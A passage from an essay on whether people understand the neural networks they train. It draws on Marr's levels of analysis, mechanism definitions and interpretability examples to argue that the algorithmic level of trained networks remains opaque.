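*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) cites the philosophers William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen, who define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function because of its parts, their operations and their organisation. This definition helps to locate the missing knowledge. The two networks have the same kinds of parts and operations, but they differ in organisation because their different weights make the units work together differently. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that people grow networks rather than build them. People choose the parts, the operations and the general layout, but training sets the weights.

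Guest and colleagues could reply that the weights are in the file, so people know the organisation too. This is a good reply for a network this small, but it no longer relies on having built the network, because a stranger with the file would know just as much. With billions of weights, having the file is not enough to see how they work together. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the term "Re-description Fallacy" for trying to settle questions about causal mechanisms by describing a language model as matrix multiplication or next-token prediction. Both descriptions are true of the model that added 36 and 59, but a reader couldn't learn from either that it used two separate paths.

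David Marr's levels of analysis, which Zednik also uses, make the disagreement clearer. According to kripken, we understand networks at the top level, where we say what a system is for, and at the bottom, where we describe the arithmetic, but we often don't understand the algorithm in between. Someone trying to beat a chess program gains very little from knowing that it plays chess or from having the computer it runs on, but a great deal from knowing that its algorithm looks only three moves ahead, because they can then prepare a threat that takes four.

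Guest and colleagues might call this a detail and say that we understand the program without it. kripken accepts that as one legitimate use of the word "understand". But then the dispute is partly about what the word means, and researchers who say they don't understand a language model are not making the mistake that Guest and colleagues accuse them of. They mean that they don't understand the algorithm in the middle, and they are right that nobody knows most of it.

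Ignorance of the data doesn't fully explain why networks are opaque. Nanda and colleagues' network first memorised its examples and only later learned to add, with the same architecture, training rule and training data throughout. Someone who knew everything about the data would still have needed to look at the network, or at least test it, to find out whether it was memorising or adding at a given point.

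Building a network brings understanding when the builder chooses each weight for a reason, as Jurafsky and Martin did with the −2 for $h_2$. People who run a training step may know exactly how it produced a weight of 0.9, but they still have to work out what that weight does.
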